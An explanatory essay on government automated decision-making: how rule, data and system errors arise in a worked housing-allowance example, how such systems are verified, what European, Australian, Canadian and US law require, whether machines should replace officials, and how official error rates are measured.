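# Automated legal decisions about citizens: how they go wrong, how to verify them before use, and how to keep people in control

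## What an automated legal decision is and where errors enter

An automated legal decision is a decision that software produces by applying law to data and that has legal effect on a person. Governments make such decisions when they assess income tax, grant or stop a benefit, classify how much care an older person needs, issue a permit, impose a fine or demand repayment of a debt. Swedish agencies have automated decisions since the 1970s, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020). The 13 agencies that answered its survey made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Of these, 121 million were fully automatic, and none relied on AI.

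A decision is fully automated when it takes effect without an official considering the individual case. People design the system and write its rules long before any decision about a particular person. A clerk may enter the claim but leaves the decision to the machine, and an office may check a sample of finished decisions, which leaves the rest unchecked. None of this amounts to considering the case. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK data-protection regulator, draws the line in much the same place. Kela, the Finnish benefits agency, uses fully automated decisions to award child benefit and to refuse social assistance to some applicants who have not sent in their bank statements.

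Software often does only part of the work. An official might judge whether a couple live together as one household, and the program then calculates what they receive. Finland's Legal Register Centre, which keeps the country's judicial registers, automates a matter only if it needs no case-by-case judgement or a person has already made that judgement, according to the agency's *Automated decision-making*. Anything else goes to an official, a step called referral.

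Software can also advise without deciding. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts legislation, lists recommendations, commentary on the law and preliminary assessments among the uses that stop short of a decision. Whether such output is advice depends on the official's power to replace it in an individual case (the override), so an official's name on a decision is weak evidence of who or what determined it. In Australian aged care, a human delegate formally decides a person's classification level but must follow prescribed rules and work from the answers in an assessment tool, according to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support* reports that a Senate inquiry heard assessors could not override the tool's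 classification.

Legal definitions of automated decision-making vary. The ICO's definition excludes systems that only apply a simple rule a person has already set, and covers those that evaluate personal information. Kela, by contrast, automates decisions only where fixed rules and undisputed facts determine the outcome. Here, "automated legal decision" covers both kinds, because a household that loses its allowance has the same interest in a correct result whichever kind of program stopped the payment.

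### Three kinds of software

The oldest kind uses rules that people write by hand. A programmer turns each provision into an instruction, and an inspector can compare each instruction with the statute. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, recommends tagging each coded rule with the section of the Act it comes from. Such code can be compact. *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language of the same name for legislation, describes the whole French family-benefit calculation in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. The calculation covers 27 articles of the social security code plus executive orders.

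The software can also be too large for any one person to understand in full, even when each line is readable. The French family-benefits agency's own benefits software has run to some 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a business language from 1959. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) add in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that reading a rule does not reveal how it will behave on real data. For example, a rule that declines benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment may work against women who have taken maternity leave, even though it doesn't mention sex.

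Models learned from data are the second kind. Developers supply past cases, and a statistical procedure derives the rule from them. What an inspector can read depends on the procedure. A logistic regression adds up weighted facts about a case and turns the sum into a probability, and an inspector can examine each weight. A deep neural network has no such list of weighted facts, so inspectors have to feed it cases and study the outputs. Even legible weights record patterns in old cases, which may include old mistakes and policies since repealed, so an inspector cannot check a weight directly against a section of an Act.

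Language models, the third kind, are trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage, and an agency then steers them with written instructions. An inspector can read the instructions, the case file that went in and the answer that came out, but an outside company usually holds the training data and the design. A language model will also produce reasons on request, in fluent legal prose. These can mislead an inspector because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that they reflect the actual basis of the output. Some language models also act as agents, looking things up in registers and taking a series of steps on their own, so an inspector has to check those steps as well as the final answer.

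A single system can combine these kinds. For example, a language model may extract the rent from a scanned lease, and hand-written rules may then calculate the allowance. People can inspect the calculation, but they can't inspect the extraction in the same way, if at all.

### A housing-allowance claim, from statute to appeal

Suppose a country has a Housing Allowance Act. Under section 4, the monthly allowance is 80 percent of a household's rent, minus 30 percent of the household's earnings above 1,000 euros that month, and never less than zero. Under section 5, the earnings of children under 18 don't count. Anna Berg pays 650 euros in rent, 50 of it for heating. She earns 1,400 euros a month, and her 16-year-old son earns 300 from a weekend job.

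Eighty percent of 650 is 520. Anna's earnings exceed the threshold by 400 euros, and 30 percent of that is 120. She should receive 520 minus 120, or 400 euros a month.

The first difficulty is that section 4 of the statute does not define rent. Anna gets 400 euros if rent includes heating and 360 if it doesn't. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, separates ambiguities of sentence structure, conflicts between provisions, and terms that legislators leave open on purpose. These open terms are the hardest to settle in code. Anna could argue to an official for the reading that favours her, but a program applies the reading its makers chose before the first claim arrived. She is bound by that reading until somebody changes the code or a court intervenes. We will assume that a court has already ruled that heating counts as rent.

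Next comes the coded rule. Written out, it needs two lines:

```
income    = total monthly earnings of members aged 18 or over
allowance = max(0, 0.80 × rent − 0.30 × max(0, income − 1000))
```

If the programmer forgets the words "aged 18 or over", the software counts the son's 300 euros, household income becomes 1,700, and the allowance falls to 310. This is a rule error, which means the software applies something other than the law. Leaving out the heating after the court's ruling would be another. The central error in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which claimed debts from welfare recipients by averaging their annual income, was also a rule error.

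Data can cause errors even when the code is correct. The program takes Anna's earnings from a national wage register. Her employer paid November's wage a day late, on 1 December, and December's on the 31st, so the register holds 2,800 euros for December. That is an accurate record of payments, but Section 4 concerns what she earned in the month, which was 1,400 euros. The program deducts 540 euros from 520, stops at zero and refuses the allowance. This is a data error, in which the program applies the right rule to facts that are wrong, missing or mean something other than what the rule requires. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that agencies' systems may define data differently, and that a system may pre-fill form fields with old information. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026) estimates that out-of-date income alone leads to about 40,000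 underpayments a year in Sweden, among some nine million decisions on the income that sets benefit levels. In the UK, incomplete travel records led the tax authority to stop Child Benefit for families who had never left the country permanently.

The calculation can fail even when the rule and the register are correct. One night the connection to the tenancy register times out while the program is fetching Anna's rent. The program treats a missing number as zero, so it calculates that she is owed no allowance. This is a system error, which means a wrong result caused by defaults, interfaces, timing, notices or surrounding procedures when the rules and the data are both correct.

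Notices can produce the same kind of error. Kela's *Automatiserade beslut på grund av att kunderna inte inlämnat ansökan om bostadsbidragets* (2024) describes a Finnish procedure for the yearly review of housing allowances. About two months before the review, the agency writes to ask for a new application. If none has arrived five days before the review date, the system ends the payment and issues the decision without an official. People who have opted out of paper post receive that decision only in their online account. If Anna's agency used the same procedure under an Act that requires the letter, a fault in the mailing queue could delay hers until after the deadline. The system would be right that she had not applied and that the rule ends the allowance in such cases, but she would lose 400 euros a month because the agency had not asked her to apply before the deadline.

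The last stage is the appeal. In Finland a person can appeal a housing-allowance decision to the Social Security Appeal Board and then to the Insurance Court. Suppose Anna challenges her award of 310 euros. The official who receives her complaint presses "recalculate", gets 310 again and confirms the decision. The program repeats its rule error, and the review procedure adds a system error by treating the repetition as a check. To find the missing 90 euros, somebody has to work out the allowance from the Act.

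### Who bears the error, and how often it repeats

In each of these versions Anna gets too little. These are wrong adverse decisions, in which the state refuses, charges or cuts off a person, wholly or in part, when it should not. A wrong favourable decision grants or excuses something the law does not allow. The NSW Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems* advises agencies in New South Wales to review both "false positives" and "false negatives". Which error counts as a false positive depends on whether a system is looking for eligible people or for fraud, whereas "adverse" and "favourable" always describe the decision's effect on the person.

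An error in a person's favour can harm them later. Say Anna's pay rises to 1,900 euros in March, which lowers her correct monthly allowance to 250 euros. She reports the change, but the agency keeps using the old figure until September. She is overpaid by 150 euros a month for six months, spends the money on rent, and then owes 900 euros. Slow handling of reported changes creates a risk of large repayment demands, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Ineffective processing of changed circumstances in the social insurance system* (2026). Complaints are a poor guide to such errors, because a person who receives too much may not notice and has little reason to complain.

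Errors also differ in how many people they affect. An official who types 4,100 instead of 1,400 harms one household. Another official will probably not make the same slip that afternoon, so a colleague who compares their files may notice that something is wrong. But when the words "aged 18 or over" are missing, every household on an allowance whose income exceeds the threshold once a minor's wages are counted loses money every month. If 5,000 households are in Anna's position, together they lose 450,000 euros a month. Comparing their files doesn't reveal the error, because all the files are wrong in the same way.

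A systematic error is one fault that repeats in every case of the same kind. Software can cause one, but so can a mistaken line in a staff manual that a whole office follows. A program can also produce an isolated error when one claimant mistypes a figure. Software adds speed and uniformity. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists a large volume of inaccurate decisions in a short period among the risks of automation. Uniformity also makes a fault easier to correct once someone has found it, because the agency can search its records for every household with an earner under 18 and recalculate.

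### Verification and the answer key

Verification means checking, with evidence, that the system decides as the law requires. A program may run without crashing and return the same figure every time but still apply the wrong rule, as Anna's appeal showed. So the check has to compare the program with something outside it.

One such thing is a set of cases whose correct outcomes are already known. Merigoux describes the usual form, a test case, which lists real or imagined facts and the result the software should give for them. Anna's circumstances and the 400 euros make one test case. The correct outcomes for a set of cases are its answer key. Lawyers are well suited to writing test cases because they apply law to facts in their work. But someone has to do the legal work for each expected result by hand, and the French income tax program has several thousand input variables.

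The answer keys used to test AI systems can also be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public collections of test cases that researchers use to compare how well AI systems apply written rules. In one collection, on US income tax, a line on the tax form tells filers to subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative. In one case the result was −1,090, and the program that generated the answer key carried the negative number forward. The key therefore recorded a refund of 387 dollars instead of a tax bill of 703 dollars, so the right answer was marked wrong. Applying the zero rule changed 27 of the collection's 300 answers.

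Xiao and Cai also found a faulty program that passed. In another tax case, Alice supports her father, Bob, and the law grants an exemption of 2,000 dollars for each of them. The program counted Bob twice and left Alice out, but it still reached the correct total of 4,000 dollars.

Two errors can also cancel out in Anna's case. If the program wrongly counts her son's 300 euros and also uses an income threshold of 1,300 euros instead of the Act's 1,000, the excess is still 400 euros, the deduction 120 and the allowance 400, as the answer key requires. Her neighbour, with the same rent and wage but no working child, gets 490 euros, which is 90 too much. To find the faults, an inspector would have to check the intermediate amounts as well as the total, or add the neighbour to the test cases.

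## Deciding whether a decision may be automated

Before an agency lets software decide cases, it has to find a legal power to do so. Statutes usually give the power to decide to an office-holder, such as a minister or chief executive, and a program may not be able to exercise it. In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official keyed details into a template system, which produced a letter offering to settle Mr Pintarich's debt, including interest, for one lump sum. He paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges sided with the tax office because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest, so in law there was no decision for him to rely on. The third judge dissented, reasoning that agencies now make decisions without any such process and that the law has to recognise those decisions.

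Legislatures can remove doubt about whether a computer may make a decision by authorising it in an Act. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Australia added a similar provision to its social security law in 2001, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counts 46 Acts with such a provision. The March 2026 drafting guidance from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel calls for express authority whenever a system itself makes a decision under legislation, but not for tasks such as sorting a department's post. Under the guidance, the Act must also name, by position or title, the person ultimately responsible.

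If no Act gives the power, the agency can ask the legislature for it or limit the software to advice.

### Separating fixed conditions from judgement

The next step is to split the decision into its elements, which are the conditions that must be met before the outcome follows and any choice that remains once they are met.

Some elements of a decision are fixed conditions. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) describes a hypothetical benefit that goes to anyone listed as a citizen in a particular database. A clerk or a program can determine eligibility by looking up the name. Other elements require somebody to weigh facts against a standard. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's examples include whether a person is "fit and proper", has made "reasonable efforts" or has appropriate qualifications. A third kind is discretion, a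 choice between lawful outcomes, which statutes often signal with the word "may".

A practical test is whether two competent officials who agree on the facts and read the Act correctly could lawfully reach different results on an element of the decision. If they could, that element calls for judgement. For example, they could differ on whether a taxi driver with a nine-year-old assault conviction is fit and proper, but not on whether someone born in 1990 is over 18.

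The wording of an Act is only a rough guide to which parts of a decision need judgement. "May" seems to give an agency a choice, but sometimes the agency must use the power once the conditions are met. "Household" looks like a fact until somebody has to judge whether two flatmates are a couple. Court rulings can also settle questions that once needed judgement. Whether Anna Berg's rent included heating was open to argument until a court ruled on it. Disputed evidence requires judgement even on simple facts. If two documents give different dates of birth, an official has to decide which to accept.

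Open terms also have clear cases. A driver convicted last month of robbing passengers is not "fit and proper" on any sensible view. An earlier version of the drafting guidance, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), suggested that agencies might write procedures listing the circumstances in which the decision-maker would always, or never, be satisfied. Software can apply such a list and leave the remaining cases to officials. The March 2026 version drops this suggestion but keeps a warning about its main legal risk, fettering, which means applying preset criteria inflexibly where the Act requires a decision on the merits of each case. In *British Oxygen* (1970), the House of Lords allowed a British ministry to follow a policy so long as it stayed willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An online form with no place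 to say something new would fail that test, so people need a way to reach an official even in clear cases.

A model trained on past decisions only partly solves the problem. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a payment available only for a "charitable purpose", where a model infers from earlier applications whether a new one qualifies. Such a model predicts what past officials would have decided. It has little evidence to draw on when an applicant's purpose is charitable in a way no earlier applicant's was, and the open wording matters most in those cases.

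### Severity, reversibility and the form of automation

The agency then asks what a person would lose through a wrong decision, how soon, and whether a later correction would make up for it. If a child benefit payment is three weeks late, paying the arrears usually makes up for the delay. But a tenant who loses a flat because the allowance stopped doesn't get the flat back when the agency pays. The grading should also account for how quickly errors are corrected, since a reversible loss can become permanent while the person waits for an appeal.

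The answers point to one of four arrangements:

- **Full automation** suits decisions in which every element is fixed, nobody disputes the facts and errors are cheap to undo.
- **Automating only favourable outcomes** means that the software can grant but never refuse. Australia can approve low-risk noise certificates for drones this way. People whom the program can't approve wait longer, and a wrong grant may still turn into a debt.
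- **Automating routine cases with referral** lets the software grant and refuse in cases that meet strict conditions, and sends the others to an official.
- **Advice only** is for decisions that turn on judgement, or in which a mistake would be grave and hard to reverse.

Two decisions about Anna show the contrast. The first sets her monthly housing allowance. The second concerns the 900 euros the agency overpaid her because it kept using her old pay figure after she reported a rise. Suppose section 9 of the Act requires the agency to recover overpayments but adds that it "may waive recovery, wholly or partly, if the person made reasonable efforts to report the change".

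| Decision | Element | Kind | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly allowance | Rent, including heating | Fixed since the court's ruling | Software |
| | Who belongs to the household | Judgement if disputed | Official if disputed |
| | Ages and monthly earnings | Fixed if undisputed | Software, with referral |
| | The calculation in section 4 | Fixed | Software |
| Recovery of 900 euros | Amount overpaid | Fixed | Software |
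| | Reasonable efforts to report | Judgement | Official |
| | Waiving all, part or nothing | Discretion | Official |

The allowance suits automation with referral. Anna could lose her home if she is refused, so a cautious agency might let the program grant and increase allowances but send refusals and cuts to an official. The software should only advise on the recovery. It can work out the 900 euros and retrieve the message in which Anna reported her raise, and an official then decides whether to waive the debt.

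The agency could make one exception and let the program waive small debts in full whenever the agency's records show that the person reported the change within a week. This automates a discretion, but only in the debtor's favour. Brennan and colleagues, who otherwise oppose automating discretion, would allow it where the benefit to the person is clear and unambiguous.

### What European law permits

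Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if the person explicitly consents, if they are necessary for a contract, or if EU or national law authorises them and includes suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will normally need authorisation by law, so it must look for a statutory power for data protection purposes too. Article 22 itself guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the result when a decision is based on consent or contract, but it lets the legislature choose the safeguards when a decision is authorised by law. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive data.

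Article 22 can apply to a two-line formula as well as to a neural network. It is less clear how much an official must be involved for a decision to fall outside it. The Court of Justice addressed a version of this question in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay, and a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise the woman could not obtain the information she needed from either company. The case concerned contracts between private parties, but its reasoning may also apply to an agency whose officials nearly always confirm a program's recommendation, even if the agency labels the output "advice".

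German law draws the clearest statutory line between fixed conditions and judgement. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. In Anna's case, the allowance could qualify for full automation, but the waiver could not. A vague term alone doesn't rule out automation, because German courts decide for themselves how most such terms apply and recognise a margin of assessment only in limited fields. Section 24 requires an authority using automation to take account of relevant facts that the person has supplied and the automated procedure would miss.

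However, much of Germany's mass administration follows different rules. The provisions for taxes and social benefits do not repeat the ban on automating discretionary decisions. They allow automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in a designated field of the return.

Britain has loosened the rule it inherited from the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. Organisations can make significant solely automated decisions on almost any ordinary legal basis for using personal data, provided that they inform people, let them make representations and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. The old restriction still applies to sensitive data such as health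 records. A council could therefore automate parking permits easily, but an agency deciding disability benefits would be using health data. It would need explicit consent or, more realistically, both a law that requires or authorises the decision and a substantial public interest in using the data. Neither version of the GDPR authorises a public body to make decisions that its own statutes do not empower it to make.

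### What the law requires before use

The EU's AI Act has a list of high-risk uses of AI. It covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also covers some systems used in migration, policing and the courts, but not ordinary tax assessment. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document and log how it works, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. A public body that uses one must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and assign competent people to oversee it. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

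The Act does not cover most plain rule-based software. It defines an AI system by its capacity to infer how to produce outputs from the inputs it receives, and a recital excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people, such as Anna's two-line formula. The boundary is less clear for older expert systems, because the same recital counts some software that reasons from encoded knowledge as AI. A language model that reads the rent from Anna's lease is an AI system, but its supplier might avoid the high-risk duties by showing that it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people.

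The AI Act's exclusion of software that follows fixed rules makes sense if the concern is unpredictability, but it has little to do with how much harm a decision can cause. Robodebt averaged people's income with a fixed formula, so a similar scheme in Europe would probably fall outside the Act. The GDPR would still apply.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sets requirements according to the effect of a decision. It covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision, including rule-based software. Before launching a system, the department answers a published questionnaire, and the score determines which of four impact levels applies. Effects range from minor, brief and reversible at Level I to very serious and irreversible at Level IV. Safeguards such as notice, expert review and explanation become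 stricter as the level rises. Systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

A questionnaire has weaknesses, because the department that wants the system also answers the questions and can lower the system's score with good mitigation measures. But unlike the AI Act, it requires the department to consider the severity and reversibility of a decision's effects for a simple formula as well as for a learned model.

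In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) from the White House budget office sets rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, binding or otherwise significant effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such a system and complete an impact assessment before deployment, then monitor it, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The definition excludes software that only follows human-written rules. The memorandum doesn't govern the states' own systems, and states decide most claims for Medicaid, food assistance and unemployment insurance.

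### Australia's unfinished framework

After Robodebt, a royal commission recommended in 2023 that Australia "consider legislative reform" to create one consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The commission wanted a clear path for people to seek review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated systems. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025. In November 2025 the Office of Parliamentary Counsel noted in its drafting guidance that the department was developing legislation for a standard framework, but the March 2026 version of the guidance no longer mentions that legislation.

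In July 2026 the government again tasked the Attorney-General with developing a framework, as one of five AI safety priorities, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

Meanwhile, Parliament was extending the power to automate. A bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent disabilities, would let the scheme's chief executive automate actions that involve discretion, an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no precedent for such a provision in Australian law. The government argued that automation would make services efficient and timely. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes one added safeguard, which requires the chief executive to publish details of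 certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The department's later *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no further amendment on automation. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, according to the NDIS website (2026).

On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a private member's bill to regulate automation across the federal government. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she argues that Parliament has been "putting out spot fires one broken system at a time", most recently in aged care, where officials could not override an assessment tool. According to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracker OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would bar automating discretionary judgements, with exceptions, and require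 a risk assessment before a system is used. It would also create a public register of systems and give the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit powers. OPAX records no progress since the bill's introduction.

A narrower duty begins on 10 December 2026. Organisations under the federal Privacy Act, including government agencies, must then disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), an issues paper from the privacy regulator, confirms that the duty covers rule-based programs. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* reports that, under the regulator's September guidance, it also covers spreadsheets with automated formulas. Systems already running are not exempt,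 according to the OAIC's *APP Guidelines APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025).

This duty should at least reveal systems that agencies have not disclosed. When the regulator checked the websites of 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions, only 17 percent disclosed that they did so. But the duty does not give people individual notice or a right to human review. Western Australia's law, in force since July 2026, requires the bodies it covers to notify people of significant automated decisions and let them request human intervention.

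### Whether a machine may replace an official

Statutes settle what an agency may do today, but legal scholars disagree about what legislatures ought to allow. Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of administrative law, argues that a government may replace officials with algorithms where the algorithms do the task better. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Alicia Lai compare machines with real officials, who get tired, forget things and have biases. On this view, an agency that rejects a program because it makes mistakes may be keeping a procedure that makes more.

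Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that US constitutional law allows room for automated decisions. The usual test of fair procedure comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case on disability benefits. The test weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of error (along with the value of extra safeguards), and the burden on the government. It does not require a human decision-maker, and an accurate program reduces the risk of error.

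Opponents reply that "better" has no clear meaning where the law leaves a choice. Edward Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher accept in an article for UTS (2026) that humans aren't always better at deciding. Their objection concerns discretionary decisions, which have no single right answer and require somebody to weigh one person's circumstances. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be liable to judgement. An official who decides a benefit claim today may need to make one next year. Making a program more accurate would not meet this objection, because a program can never be a claimant.

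A person can be questioned about a decision, give reasons for it and change their mind on hearing something new. This is a good reason to leave decisions to officials who have the time and authority to do those things, but many officials don't. An official who must follow a manual line by line exercises little judgement. When an Australian statute names the head of a department as the decision-maker, that person will never have seen most of the files.

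There are two kinds of answerability. One is responsibility for the system, which a named person can bear without looking at any individual case. If the law allows only one correct result, as with Anna's allowance, that person can answer for a wrong figure by having it corrected, and comparing error rates, as Coglianese does, is the right way to choose between a clerk and a program. The other is an official's duty to consider the particular person. When an Act provides that the agency "may" waive a debt, that consideration is part of what the legislature has given the debtor, and a program does not provide it, even if it makes fewer errors.

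Coglianese's own conditions narrow the disagreement, because they require an agency to state the program's goal precisely and to have enough data from cases like those the program will decide. A standard such as "fit and proper" fails the first condition unless somebody has already decided what it means. Decisions such as disability support are harder, because officials may disagree widely about similar people and a program could at least treat them alike. Supporters of automation consider that consistency fairer. Opponents answer that a program that weighs the wrong factors will do so for everyone, and that the person affected still needs someone with the power to listen and change the result.

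## Measuring human error and setting the standard the system must meet

To apply Coglianese's test of whether an algorithm does a task better than people do, an agency first has to measure how often its own officials get it wrong. A housing-allowance program that gets 3 percent of claims wrong is an improvement if officials get 8 percent wrong, but not if they get 1 percent wrong.

Both rates must also come from the same cases, because an agency may give a program the simple claims and leave officials the difficult ones. Suppose officials get 6 percent of the difficult claims wrong and the program gets 3 percent of the simple ones wrong. If those officials would have got only 1 percent of the simple claims wrong, automation has tripled the errors on those claims, even though the program's measured error rate is half the officials' rate.

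### Re-deciding a random sample

The agency first draws a random sample of finished cases, including refusals and terminations. Someone removes the original outcome and reasons from each file, since a reviewer who sees them may go along with them. Two experts then decide each case separately, from the Act and the evidence. If they disagree, they discuss the case, and a third expert decides it if they still can't agree. The agency uses the resulting decisions as an answer key to mark both the officials' original decisions and the program's decisions on the same files.

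Suppose the sample has 500 files and the experts initially disagree on 40. They settle 30 and conclude that the Act allows either result in the other 10, so the agency leaves those out. Of the remaining 490, officials got 29 wrong (5.9 percent) and the program got 15 wrong (3.1 percent). The 40 disagreements are also worth recording, because if two experts differ on 8 percent of files before they talk, the agency should look closely at who decided the correct answers behind a supplier's claim of 99 percent accuracy.

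Experts who only read the file will miss facts that never reached it. Before 2021–22, British reviewers checked State Pension payments using only information the government already held. They have since contacted pensioners as well, which revealed new types of error, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). It therefore helps to ask both whether each decision was right on the evidence available at the time and whether it was right on the true facts, because a claimant can lose money even when the official judged the available evidence correctly.

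One cheaper method is to test officials on invented cases, but Auerbach and Sobel (2026) note in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* that these may not resemble real work and that people may handle them differently from real ones. Another is to compare each official with colleagues, but this can't reveal a mistake that all of them make.

Appeal results are cheaper still, but easy to misread. Imagine two offices that each refuse 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly, so 10 percent of refusals at each office are errors. At the first, 200 people appeal and 120 win, an overturn rate of 60 percent. At the second, 1,000 appeal and 300 win, a rate of 30 percent. Overturn rates can differ from error rates because few people appeal, and those who do are not a random sample. An appeal body may also confirm a wrong decision, or reverse a reasonable one because new evidence has arrived. *What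 to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), from APHSA, the association of US state human-services agencies, makes the same point about later reviews of food-assistance cases, which may draw on information the original caseworker didn't have.

### Error rates in food assistance, benefits and asylum

SNAP, the US food-assistance program, has a two-stage review that comes fairly close to the method above. The states run the program and check a random sample of their own cases, about 50,000 a year in total. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then reviews about half of these again, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Quality Control*. In fiscal year 2023, the federal review raised the national error rate from the 11.02 percent that states had reported to 11.68 percent, and Delaware's from 13.88 to 22.80 percent.

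The SNAP payment error rate, which adds overpayments and underpayments together as a share of benefits, was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026). In fiscal year 2024, overpayments were 9.26 percent and underpayments were 1.67 percent (USDA, 2025). Households cause many of these errors, for example by not reporting a pay rise. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025) attributes 6.65 of the 11.68 percentage points in fiscal year 2023 to state agencies, along with 82 percent of underpayments. About 16 percent of cases that year contained a payment error.

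The payment error rate depends heavily on what USDA counts as an error. For fiscal year 2025, USDA ignored errors of up to $57, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2025* (2024). With a similar tolerance in euros, the 40 euros a month that Anna Berg loses if the program leaves out her heating would not count as an error. But in 2022 USDA began treating the whole benefit as an overpayment after certain procedural errors, even if the household received the right amount, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*.

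The rate also leaves out everyone whom a state turned away. USDA measures those cases separately, and the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) puts errors in denials, terminations and suspensions at 43.81 percent, but that figure includes unclear notices, missed deadlines and faulty procedure. The agency's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* separates these out for fiscal year 2023 and reports that the decision itself was inaccurate in 17 percent of cases. That figure, about ten times the underpayment rate, is the most useful American one for anyone planning to automate refusals.

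Britain separates official error from fraud and claimants' mistakes. An error is official if it results from a delay, a failure to act or a mistaken assessment by government, and nobody outside government materially contributed to it. Specialists check a sample of claims. In the year to March 2026, official error led to overpayments of 0.4 percent of benefit spending and underpayments of another 0.4 percent (£1.2 billion), according to the Department for Work and Pensions. The rates were much higher for Pension Credit, a means-tested top-up for older people, with 2.0 percent overpaid through official error and 1.3 percent underpaid. For Disability Living Allowance, which mostly goes to children and older people, 7 in 100 claims were paid too little and 2 in 100 too much.

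Some of the British rates are old. The department measures only five or six benefits directly each year, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026), and its rate for Attendance Allowance, a disability benefit for pensioners, comes from claims sampled in 2020–21. The British rate of 0.4 percent also doesn't show that British officials are many times better than American ones, because nearly half the British spending is on the State Pension, which depends on far fewer changing facts than food assistance does. Officials in both countries work with computers, so some errors attributed to officials may be rule errors or data errors in existing software.

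For decisions that require judgement, most of the evidence compares officials with each other. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by the US data research group TRAC, reports that one judge in San Francisco granted asylum in 97.1 percent of cases over about six years and another in 4.8 percent. If the two had heard identical cases, they would have disagreed in at least 92 of every 100.

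They may not have heard similar cases, though. Auerbach and Sobel note that some judges are more likely to get certain kinds of case, such as those involving minors, and that judges serve in different years. Equal grant rates don't prove consistency either, since two judges who each grant half their cases might agree on all of them or on none. To account for these problems, Auerbach and Sobel took applications filed between 2007 and 2014 and compared each judge only with colleagues scheduled in the same court on the day of the first hearing. Across some 92,000 cases, they found limited disparity and substantial potential agreement.

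This is evidence against the popular view that asylum is a lottery, but it isn't conclusive. The study counts every case that didn't end in a grant as the same outcome, and about 60 percent were withdrawn, abandoned or otherwise closed. Judges could agree on the outcome of many of those cases without agreeing on who deserves asylum. The study also leaves out people who first applied after the government had begun deportation proceedings.

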